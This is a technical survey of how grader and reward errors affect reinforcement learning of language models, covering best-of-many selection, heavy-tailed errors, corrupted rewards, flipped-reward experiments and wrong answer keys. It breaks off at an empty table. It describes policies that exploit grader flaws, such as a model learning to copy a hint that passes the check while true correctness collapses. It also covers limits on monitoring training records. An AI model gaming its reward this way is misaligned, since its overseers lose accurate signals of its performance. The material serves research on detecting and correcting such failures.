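The effect of a consistent grading error depends on how often the policy repeats the response. A policy almost never writes the same essay twice, so an error tied to one exact wording affects one update and then acts like random noise. A short final answer may recur hundreds of times, with the same error each time. Learned graders also tend to give similar texts similar scores, so a mistake on one essay probably extends to others like it, and the policy can then move towards all of them.

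### Choosing the best of many samples

Fixed errors also matter without training. Graders are often used to score many sampled responses once each and keep the one with the highest score. That response usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the grader's error favoured it. Regrading the candidates and averaging their scores removes this advantage only if the error changes independently each time a response is graded.

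Let the score be $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ an error independent of it. If both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, the expected true quality of a response is a constant fraction of its score above the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)}\,U$$

When quality and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half. The best of 100 samples then has an average true quality 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 under a perfect grader. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 2.29 and 3.24. The errors reduce the gain, but selecting from more samples still gives better responses.

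Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version. If quality has no upper bound, the error is independent of quality, and extreme errors are rare enough, then the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. They also prove a similar result for the KL-penalized optimum, where true quality grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

### Heavy tails

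The result reverses if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. About one response in a thousand has an error above 10, while only one in 3.5 million has a true quality above 5. Almost every response that scores above 10 therefore does so because of its error alone, and the average true quality of these responses is only about 0.3. At a threshold of 100 it is about 0.03, and as the threshold rises further it approaches 0, the average for responses picked at random.

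Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They show that it can happen despite a KL penalty, because a policy can behave like the starting model nearly all the time and occasionally produce a response with an enormous grader error. In the t-distribution example, a policy that produces an error above 1,000 once in a thousand responses gains about 1.5 in average reward for a KL divergence of about 0.013. By comparison, the closing sentence needed a KL divergence of 3.2 to gain 0.24.

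The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would grow large under an ordinary penalty. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Scores for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token strings with unusually high rewards, but using even the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of over 13.

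Rubric scores and right-or-wrong verdicts lie between 0 and 1, and rewards with an upper limit cannot have heavy tails. The favourable theorems also assume that error is independent of quality, and for the graders discussed here that assumption is a larger worry than heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses receive them, and they are large in both directions. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so raising the score threshold eventually stops improving average quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that true quality fell under heavy optimization of a reward model, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is dependence between error and quality.

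### A few corrupted states

Even when errors are limited in size, a single badly placed one can do great damage. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that move between states and collect a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In some states, the observed reward differs from the true one. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward, so the robot can maximize its observed reward by staying there. They distinguish this from ordinary noise because the observed reward is wrong on average.

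"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best possible behaviour. Its first theorem shows that, without assumptions about which rewards are corrupt, every strategy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst strategy. This is because for any set of observations there is another possible world in which every true reward $\dot r$ becomes $1-\dot r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent sees the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and behaviour that earns a lot of true reward in one earns little in the other.

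The second theorem adds assumptions that should make the problem easier. At most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are plentiful. Even so, with 100 states that might be corrupt, an agent that maximizes observed reward has a worst-case regret of 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that looks best. With just two corrupt states, that state may actually be the worst, while the one that looks worst is the best. An agent that knows about the corruption and tries to infer the true rewards does no better, because it can't tell from its observations which states are corrupt.

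These are worst cases, and two errors in arbitrary states would usually have little effect. But an optimizer moves toward the highest observed reward, so the share of states with errors matters less than whether one of those states has the highest observed reward. In the KL example too, a feature initially present in 1% of answers came to dominate because it received the highest reward.

Everitt and colleagues attribute the problem to the agent observing a state's reward only while in that state, so no other observation can contradict an inflated reward. If the agent can also observe that reward from other states, it can compare the observations. They prove that the agent learns the true rewards when each state's reward can be observed either from one state known to be reliable or from more than twice as many states as could be corrupt. For language models, the nearest equivalent to observing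 a reward from another state is a second assessment whose errors have different causes from the grader's.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

The closing sentence spread because answers with it outscored answers without it. A right-or-wrong grader, however, gives an accepted wrong answer the same reward as an accepted right one, so under the covariance identity the ratio between them stays the same. Both become more common as rejected answers become rarer, so the share of right answers to a given prompt cannot fall as long as the grader accepts every right answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that this share can fall in a more realistic model of training.

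They assume a fixed grader that never rejects a right answer. Let $A$ be the share of all responses that the grader accepts, and $h$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of right answers is $C=A(1-h)$, and it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=(1-h)\frac{dA}{dt}-A\frac{dh}{dt}$$

The first term is the gain from rising acceptance, and the second is the loss from a growing share of wrong responses among those accepted. When the loss is larger than the gain, correctness falls while reward rises. For example, if the grader accepts 80% of responses and 30% of the accepted responses are wrong, a one-point rise in acceptance comes with a fall in correctness if $h$ rises by more than about 0.9 points.

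Ordinary gradient ascent on a model's parameters can raise $h$ even when both kinds of answer earn the same reward. The idealized dynamics raise the log-probability of equally rewarded responses at the same rate, but gradient ascent generally doesn't. Moya and colleagues give an example with three responses, one correct, one wrong but accepted and one rejected, each with its own adjustable parameter. The gradient for each accepted response is proportional to its current probability, so the more common one makes up a growing share of the accepted responses. If the three start at 10%, 60% and 30%, the correct response begins losing probability at once, even though no response earns a higher reward. Rad and colleagues' model contains the same effect among correct answers.

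For a model whose responses share parameters, they derive the growth of the odds that an accepted answer is wrong:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{1-h}=A(1-A)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+h\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

Each $s$ is the direction in which a parameter change most quickly raises the log-probability of one group of answers, where $H$ is accepted wrong answers, $G$ is right answers and $N$ is rejected answers. The product $(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)$ is positive if a change that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over right ones. This could happen if both kinds of accepted answer share a format and the wrong ones show it more strongly. The last term is never negative and is proportional to $h$, so it favours accepted wrong answers more strongly as they become more common.

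A small simulation tested the formula on eight prompts with 48 possible responses each. The grader accepted two thirds of the initial policy's responses. When 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, correctness rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. In the 30% case, changing only the features of the rejected responses removed the decline. The error rate measured before training is therefore not enough to determine whether correctness will rise or fall.

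### What the training record cannot reveal

A training run records every prompt, response, verdict and update. Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor using only this record cannot be guaranteed to detect wrong answers the grader accepted. They compare a case in which every accepted answer is right with one in which some are wrong. The grader returns the same verdicts in both, so the algorithm makes the same updates and leaves the same record. The monitor must therefore raise alarms equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

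Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help identify them. Any division of the accepted answers into right and wrong fits the record as well as the opposite division, so a monitor's guess about a particular answer is wrong at least half the time under one of the two. Automatic correction based on the record also fails, because an update that reduces wrong answers under one division reduces right answers under the other.

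A KL penalty has the same limitation. It bounds how far the policy moves, and so how much the share of accepted errors can change, but it doesn't control the direction. The bound is also loose. If training starts at 70% acceptance with a penalty weight of 0.05, the bound on the change in the share exceeds 100 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out any possible change.

These results concern guarantees that hold regardless of which responses are correct, so a monitor may still work. A person who knows the subject and reads the responses can use outside knowledge to rule out many of the possibilities. Detection has to rely on such knowledge because the reward curve and any quantity computed from it are the same whichever responses are correct.

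### What audits add

An audit here means obtaining a gold label for an accepted response. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct training updates. Their method estimates the direction that makes the audited errors more common and subtracts it from the update. Because right and wrong answers share parameters, this subtraction could also make right answers rarer. They therefore first remove the part of the correction that would slow the growth of acceptance. If acceptance keeps growing and accepted errors become rarer, right answers must become more common. They prove that this happens if the audits cover all the errors the policy produces and the correction reduces those errors more than the reward increases them.

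The auditor doesn't need to check every accepted response. If it picks responses at random with a known probability and weights each error by the inverse of that probability, the estimate is correct on average. With few audits, the estimate is noisy, and a single correction may be in the wrong direction.

To test this on a language model, they trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace six digits with six pairs of digits according to a rule. The grader checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the right final pair but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed the check. They first trained the model on examples of correct solutions, copied hints and answers the grader would reject. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses, without a KL penalty, and repeated each setting five times.

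| Training | Audited share of accepted responses | Accepted by the grader | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with correction | one quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |

With GRPO alone, the reward curve was close to perfect even though correctness fell almost to zero. The corrected runs ended with nearly the same reward. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took about 72 labels per run. Runs that subtracted the error direction without the protective step ended at least as well, with 98.4% correct under full auditing, but improved more slowly. After five rounds they had reached 66% on a separate set of prompts, compared with 85% for the full method.

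The experiment's setup made the failure more likely and the cure easier. The researchers taught the model to copy the hint before reinforcement learning began, and 56% of its accepted answers were already wrong at that point. In a second setting the figure was 61%, and correctness fell to 0.5%. They did not test a language model whose accepted answers were mostly right at the start, and the simulated task suggests that the outcome could then be different. The cure was easier because the audits contained no mistakes and all the errors came from a single shortcut. A policy with many rare shortcuts would need more labels, since an audit of a quarter of the responses will often miss a shortcut that appears in one response in a hundred.

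## Experiments that flip rewards at random

In theory, if a grader's errors are independent, they should slow training but not misdirect it, as long as Youden's J stays above zero. Researchers test this by flipping some of a reliable grader's verdicts at random. If they flip "right" and "wrong" verdicts at the same rate $p$, J is $1-2p$, so flipping 40% of verdicts leaves a J of 0.2. The published results seem to conflict. Some policies lost almost nothing when a fifth of the verdicts were wrong, while others lost more than ten points at a similar J.

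### Flipping whole questions and groups

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for whole questions, so that wrong answers to an affected question earned the reward and right answers did not. They trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares each response's reward with a learned prediction instead of with the rewards of a group. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B solved 4.82% of the MATH-500 problems before training and 75.85% after training with clean rewards. With the rewards of 40% of questions flipped, it reached 72.02%. At 50%, where J is zero, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

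Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar experiment on Python programming. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short problems from the MBPP collection and evaluated it on 90 others. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests that the program passes. In their main experiment, with probability $p$, they flipped every test result for all 16 responses in a group, and they redrew the flips each time a problem came up. The untrained model scored 0.487. The table gives the average of two evaluations near the end of training, scored with correct test results.

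| Groups flipped | J | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (very wide) |

The losses are small up to 30% noise, but the intervals include larger ones and reflect only variation between runs on the same 90 problems. Plesner and colleagues therefore decline to name a noise level that is safe in general. The size of the loss also depends on the measure. At 40% noise, the share of problems the policy solved on a single attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, while the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 89.4%.

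They also trained Qwen3 8B on 250 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. The best score on a harder set was 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with rewards flipped in 5% of groups, and 0.603 with 30%. Each score comes from a single run, and clean training had improved the model by only six points, which left little gain for the noise to reduce.

Flipping a whole group is an unusually mild kind of error for GRPO. It turns each reward $r$ into $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves the sizes unchanged. The average advantage is then

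$$(1-p)A-pA=(1-2p)A$$

When correct updates outnumber exactly opposite ones, their sum still moves the policy in the right direction. This holds exactly only while the policy is close to the one that generated the responses, because GRPO limits how far a single batch can move the policy.

### Flipping single responses

Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of flipping 10% of the test results. They flipped all the results in a group of responses, the results of one test across a group, all the results for one response, or each result independently. A response gets the same average reward under all four methods, but the best scores differ.

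| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| The whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, across the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| One response, across its tests | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Nothing (each result flips alone) | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The best score fell by at most 1.4 points when errors affected the whole group alike, and by 3.0 to 4.6 points when they affected responses separately. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, but both models show the same pattern.

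A likely reason is that flipping rewards separately creates false differences within groups where all the responses deserve the same reward. Suppose all 16 programs in a group pass every test. A perfect grader gives them equal rewards, so their advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. If the whole group flips, all 16 get a reward of 0, and the advantages are still zero. But if each response flips separately with a probability of 10%, more than 80% of such groups will contain at least one flipped response. If exactly one flips, dividing by the standard deviation gives that correct program an advantage of nearly −4. These false differences cancel on average, but they add noise to every update, and they become more frequent as the policy improves and more of its groups are entirely correct.

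Correlated errors are therefore not always worse than independent ones. The correlation that Xin found within groups makes the verdicts less informative about a group's average quality. But GRPO learns from the differences between responses in a group, and an error that affects them all equally creates no false differences.

### A high score from an uninformative grader

Plesner and colleagues also tested a grid of 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates. The best score was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%. J is zero in the last case, yet the policy improved by almost 30 points from its starting score of 0.487.

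Much of the explanation is that one part of the reward was never flipped. A response without a properly marked block of code always received −0.25, while every other response received between 0 and 1. Including a code block therefore always earned a higher reward than omitting it, even when the test results were worthless. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before it finished an answer. Suppose it left out the code in a third of its answers and passed 85% of the tests in the rest. It would score about 0.48, and it could reach 0.85 by learning to finish its answers, without getting better at programming. These numbers are invented, because the paper doesn't report how often answers lacked code, but they show how large the effect could be.

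The way the grid produces errors strengthens this formatting signal. For each group, the software makes two independent random decisions, one to turn all passes into failures and one to turn all failures into passes. If only one of them occurs, every program in the group gets the same reward. With false negative rate $a$ and false positive rate $b$, the group's advantages are

- intact with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$,
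- reversed with probability $ab$,
- erased with probability $a+b-2ab$.

At 50% each, a quarter of the groups are intact, a quarter are reversed and half are erased. If an erased group includes some responses without code, its rewards differ only by the formatting penalty, so the update teaches the policy only to write a code block.

Reporting the best evaluation also inflates the scores. Each run evaluated the policy about 26 times, and the grid shows the highest score from each run. In the main experiment at 50%, the best scores of four runs averaged 0.599, but their scores at the last evaluation they all reached averaged 0.347, with large differences between runs. The 0.781 comes from two runs that used the same random seed, and the paper gives no final score for them.

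The grid can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves all three probabilities unchanged, so swapped settings should give the same result apart from chance and a negligible numerical effect. Their best scores nevertheless differ by up to 2.6 points. For example, the best score was 0.886 with 15% false negatives and 50% false positives, and 0.860 with the rates reversed. That gap reflects how much single runs vary, and Plesner and colleagues warn against inferring a general preference for precision or recall from the grid. The coding experiment in *Rate or Fate?* is better evidence on whether one type of error is worse. It flipped verdicts on individual responses and found false positives more harmful at the same J.

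### Larger losses in mathematics

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped each response's verdict separately and found much larger losses. They trained small models on GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) and MATH (competition math problems). Most of their runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after ten passes through the training data. The last column gives the results with their correction for known error rates.

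| Model and test | False positives, false negatives | J | Clean | Noisy | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 74.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 65.7 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
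| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 |
| | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 |
| | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

On GSM8K, accuracy falls steadily as J falls. On MATH, the results depend more on the model than on J. At a J of 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points while Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing, although the two models are similar in size and did equally well with clean rewards.

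*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* tests the same error rates of 10% and 20% with standard GRPO on four models, and measures accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. Uncorrected noise lowered the average score, and both of the paper's corrections brought it close to the clean-training score for the Qwen and Llama models. Noise can also lower scores outside the training subject. Gupta and Joshi cite Llama-3.2-3B, whose score on a test of school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9% when it trained on the noisy rewards without correction.

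Cai and colleagues then made the errors depend on the form of the answer, so they were no longer random. The grader accepted 20% of wrong answers in any form. It rejected 5% of correct answers in standard form, but 45% of those in a riskier form, such as a decimal or an answer outside the expected box. J was therefore 0.75 for standard answers and 0.35 for riskier ones. Without correction, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6%. The corrected runs reached 31.2% and 31.9%. The positive J values don't explain why the uncorrected run finished below its starting point. The bias against riskier forms shouldn't have been very harmful either, since the model could avoid most of the false negatives by writing its answers in standard form.

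### What the corrections add

In Dr. GRPO, the correction has less effect than its formula suggests. Comparing each reward with the group mean cancels all of the correction except the division by J, which multiplies the reward part of each update by $1/J$. This makes the whole update larger and the KL penalty relatively lighter. AdamW, the optimizer that El Mansouri and colleagues used, rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients, which undoes most of the enlargement and leaves mainly the lighter penalty. At a J of 0.7, the correction is equivalent to reducing the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.007.

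Such a small change seems unlikely to raise Llama-3.2-1B by 11 points, to five points above the clean run. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, helping the policy do well on new problems. The gain could also be due to chance, since they used one fixed random seed throughout.

By their own algebra, correcting the rewards alone has no effect in standard GRPO, so a run with only that change should match an uncorrected run. But for Qwen3-0.6B with one reward model as the grader, the uncorrected run reached 76.5% and the corrected run 72.8%. They take the drop as evidence that the correction also needs an adjustment to the standard deviation, but it must come from chance or from details of the software. Still, the corrected run finished ahead in all 22 full-length comparisons that used Dr. GRPO, which would be very unlikely if the correction did nothing.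 The benefit appears real, but its size is uncertain, and the formula alone doesn't account for it. They don't include a noisy run with a lighter KL penalty and no correction, which would be a useful comparison.

Cai and colleagues put their corrected values directly into the training objective and bypass GRPO's usual normalization. Their corrected and uncorrected runs therefore also differ in normalization, which may explain some of the gain. They also tested their methods with deliberately wrong error rates. The version that divides by J did well when the assumed rates were too low but worse when they were too high, because overestimating the rates makes J too small and dividing by it magnifies the noise. The version that uses only the false negative rate was barely affected.

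### Corrections with real graders

The same corrections give smaller gains when the errors come from real graders. El Mansouri and colleagues trained on GSM8K with two reward models instead of the answer key.

| Reward model | Estimated J | Model trained | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| | | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
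| | | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |

Both policies learned more from the reward model with the lower J. Estimating J from artificially altered answers may have contributed to this, as may errors that depend on the content of the response. On a set of programming problems where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the correction raised one policy's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% and the other's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

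Cai and colleagues used a small language model to recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, since the checker rejects some correct answers. They estimated the checker's false negative rate during training from the share of rejections that the language model reversed. Correcting the updates with this estimate raised the average score of all four models they trained by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. Restoring credit only to the answers that the small language model accepted helped just one of the four. Replacing the checker with the small language model lowered the score for all four, and Llama-3.2-3B ended at 8.7%, below its starting score of 12.6%.

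Plesner and colleagues also replaced the software tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy finished at 0.869, close to the clean runs. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652, while the grader's own scores kept rising. Both graders recognized over 90% of the successful results, but the smaller one's predictions of a pass were wrong more often. The policy it trained finished well below the policies whose test results were flipped for 40% of groups. Each grader was used in only one run, and its accuracy was measured on its own policy's responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the gap. It does show that tolerance of random flips is a poor guide to how well a policy will do when a language model grades it.

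### Why the same noise costs more in some runs

The experiments probably differ most in how much training they used. In the main runs of Plesner and colleagues, the model went through 374 problems about 33 times, giving 16 responses to each problem every time. The grader therefore marked more than 500 responses per problem, drawing new errors throughout. El Mansouri and colleagues had 50 responses per problem marked, and the coding experiment in *Rate or Fate?* had only 16. At a J of 0.7, the runs of Plesner and colleagues lost about 1% of the improvement that clean training gave, while the *Rate or Fate?* experiment lost more than a quarter. We would expect this difference if noise mainly delays learning.

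The KL penalty probably explains little. Plesner and colleagues used none, and El Mansouri and colleagues used a weight of 0.01. In theory a penalty makes the loss permanent, but this weight is very small. In Dr. GRPO, training can multiply the odds of a right answer by up to $e^{J/\beta}$ before the penalty stops it. With $\beta = 0.01$, even a $J$ of 0.1 gives a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is enough to raise the solve rate on a problem from 10% to almost 100%. The penalty would matter much more with weights nearer 1.

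Clipping has a clearer effect. GRPO normally uses it to remove the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has left a set range, for instance 20% below to 28% above its value when the policy wrote the response. This limits how much one batch of wrong rewards can change the policy. Plesner and colleagues used this range. El Mansouri and colleagues left clipping out of their main runs but restored it in a short test with Llama-3.2-1B, where uncorrected accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.4% at a J of 0.7 and from 41.8% to 47.8% at a J of 0.3. A much tighter range removed the benefit. They didn't repeat the test with clean rewards, so clipping may help for reasons unrelated to noise.

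The starting model also matters, though neither its family nor its size predicts how. Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed in the experiment by Lv and colleagues, was also unstable with clean rewards in the programming task, where its score peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505. Noise may only have sped up a failure that the model was already prone to. Llama-3.2-3B, however, was the most robust model in the mathematics experiments.

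The unit of flipping cannot explain the whole difference, since flipping single responses lowered scores by less than 5 points at a J of 0.8 in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, while Qwen3-4B lost almost 13 at 0.7. A fair test would vary one setting at a time on the same model and task, with several runs for each. None of these studies does this for all three of training length, clipping and the KL penalty.

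## Wrong answer keys and uninformative rewards

A mistake in an answer key affects every grading of that problem, whereas a random flip affects only one. Suppose the key gives 12 where the right answer is 15. The grader then rejects every response that ends in 15 and accepts every response that ends in 12. These errors are systematic because they depend on the prompt.

When the answer key is wrong, the grader accepts no right answers, so the true positive rate is zero. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that match the key, and Youden's J is the negative of that share. If no response matches the key, J is 0, all responses get the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If half the wrong answers match, J is −0.5, and training pushes the policy away from the right answer. For example, if the right answer is 15 and the key is 12, then in a group of 16 responses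 with eight 15s, four 12s and four other wrong answers, each 12 gets an advantage of +1.73. Every other response, right or wrong, gets −0.58.

### Answers the policy can and cannot produce

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label active if the policy has some chance of producing it and inactive if it has none. A language model gives almost any string at least a tiny probability, so the practical distinction is whether the wrong answer appears among the sampled responses.

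They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced between 10% and 90% of the labels. For inactive labels they used strings the model was unlikely to write. For active labels they used wrong answers that the policy gave during training, because the policy might never give a wrong answer chosen beforehand. Their active labels change as the policy changes, whereas a real answer key stays fixed. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests and three tests of other knowledge and reasoning. The untrained model averaged 24.8 on the mathematics tests and 27.7 on the others.

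| Wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active labels did more harm than inactive ones at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. With 90% inactive labels, only 80 problems gave any useful signal, yet the mathematics score still rose by more than 11 points. The table has no row for clean labels, so it doesn't show how much the noise lowered scores overall. Chance probably affects some entries, since the score fell 5.8 points when the rise from 10% to 30% inactive labels removed 160 usable problems, but only 2.5 points when another 480 were lost. Active labels were also more harmful in two larger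 models at 50% noise. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 46.8 with inactive labels and 40.5 with active ones, and a Llama model of the same size scored 44.2 and 38.1.

The policy can improve even when half the labels reward its mistakes, because all problems share the same parameters. An update that favours sound reasoning on a correctly labelled problem also makes the right answer to a mislabelled one more likely. In the analysis by Yang and colleagues, the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong label on a mislabelled problem change in proportion to

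$$\gamma(1-\rho)G_c-\rho\,G_n$$

where $\rho$ is the share of wrong labels, and $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. The coupling $\gamma$ measures how much learning from the first kind of problem helps with the second. The right answer gains ground as long as

$$\rho<\frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c+G_n}$$

If the two kinds of advantage are equally large, the highest tolerable share of wrong labels is 50% for a coupling of 1, 33% for 0.5 and 9% for 0.1. This limit therefore depends on the model and on how much the problems have in common. The proof also assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label.

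In the run with 50% active labels, the policy's most common answer was soon right on more than 60% of both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled problems, and the mislabelled ones fell behind only later. Yang and colleagues use this early phase to repair labels. They replace a label with the policy's most common answer if that answer's share has been growing and it has also been the most common answer over past rounds. At 50% noise, this raised the mathematics score from 35.5 to 41.9 with active labels and from 36.1 to 44.9 with inactive ones. The method can't repair a label if the policy consistently prefers the same wrong answer.

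### One problem with different answer keys

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. The reference answer is 12.8, although the exact value is closer to 12.7. Before training, 57.8% of the model's answers were 12.7 and 6.3% were 12.8. The researchers changed only the answer key. They also ran the same training without any reward, keeping only the KL penalty, weight decay and an entropy bonus, which encourages varied responses.

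| Label | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (original) | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| 12.7 (more accurate) | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| 929725 (wrong, and the model doesn't give it) | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| No reward | 65.4 | 7.1 |

The label 929725 gave about the same MATH-500 score as no reward, as expected of an inactive label. The label 4 lowered the score by a further seven points. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the two wrong labels gave about the same score.

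The untrained model scored 36.0 on MATH-500, so it gained 21 points even when the grader rewarded only a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues think much of the gain from some training problems comes from correcting the format of the model's answers. They also report the best of many evaluations, which inflates the scores. In a run with every part of the training objective removed, which should leave the model unchanged, the best score was still 39.8. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, though the 7.4-point gap between 57.0 and 64.4 is larger.

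### Two studies that disagree

Two studies from 2026 built wrong labels from a model's own mistakes and reached different conclusions about moderate noise. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started with an existing set of Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers that had been marked wrong. They checked 20 and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checking software didn't recognise an equivalent form. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, compared the labels with these lists, and removed 16.4% of the problems. They found no errors in a final manual check of 100 examples.

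They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. With every label wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on clean labels, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition. It also did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over the tests, the gap from clean training grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. They conclude that no level of label noise is safe.

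The training reward was misleadingly high with wrong labels, averaging about two and a half times its value with right ones, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. Training on wrong labels also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. With several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. They tested seven pairings of a Qwen or Llama model with mathematics, science or graph puzzles. With up to 30% wrong labels, most pairings performed about as well as with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science at 70%, while Llama models in those subjects and Qwen on graph puzzles got worse from 50% on. For Llama in mathematics, the training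 reward rose almost equally fast at every noise level, which suggests that the model was memorising the labels, whether right or wrong.

| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
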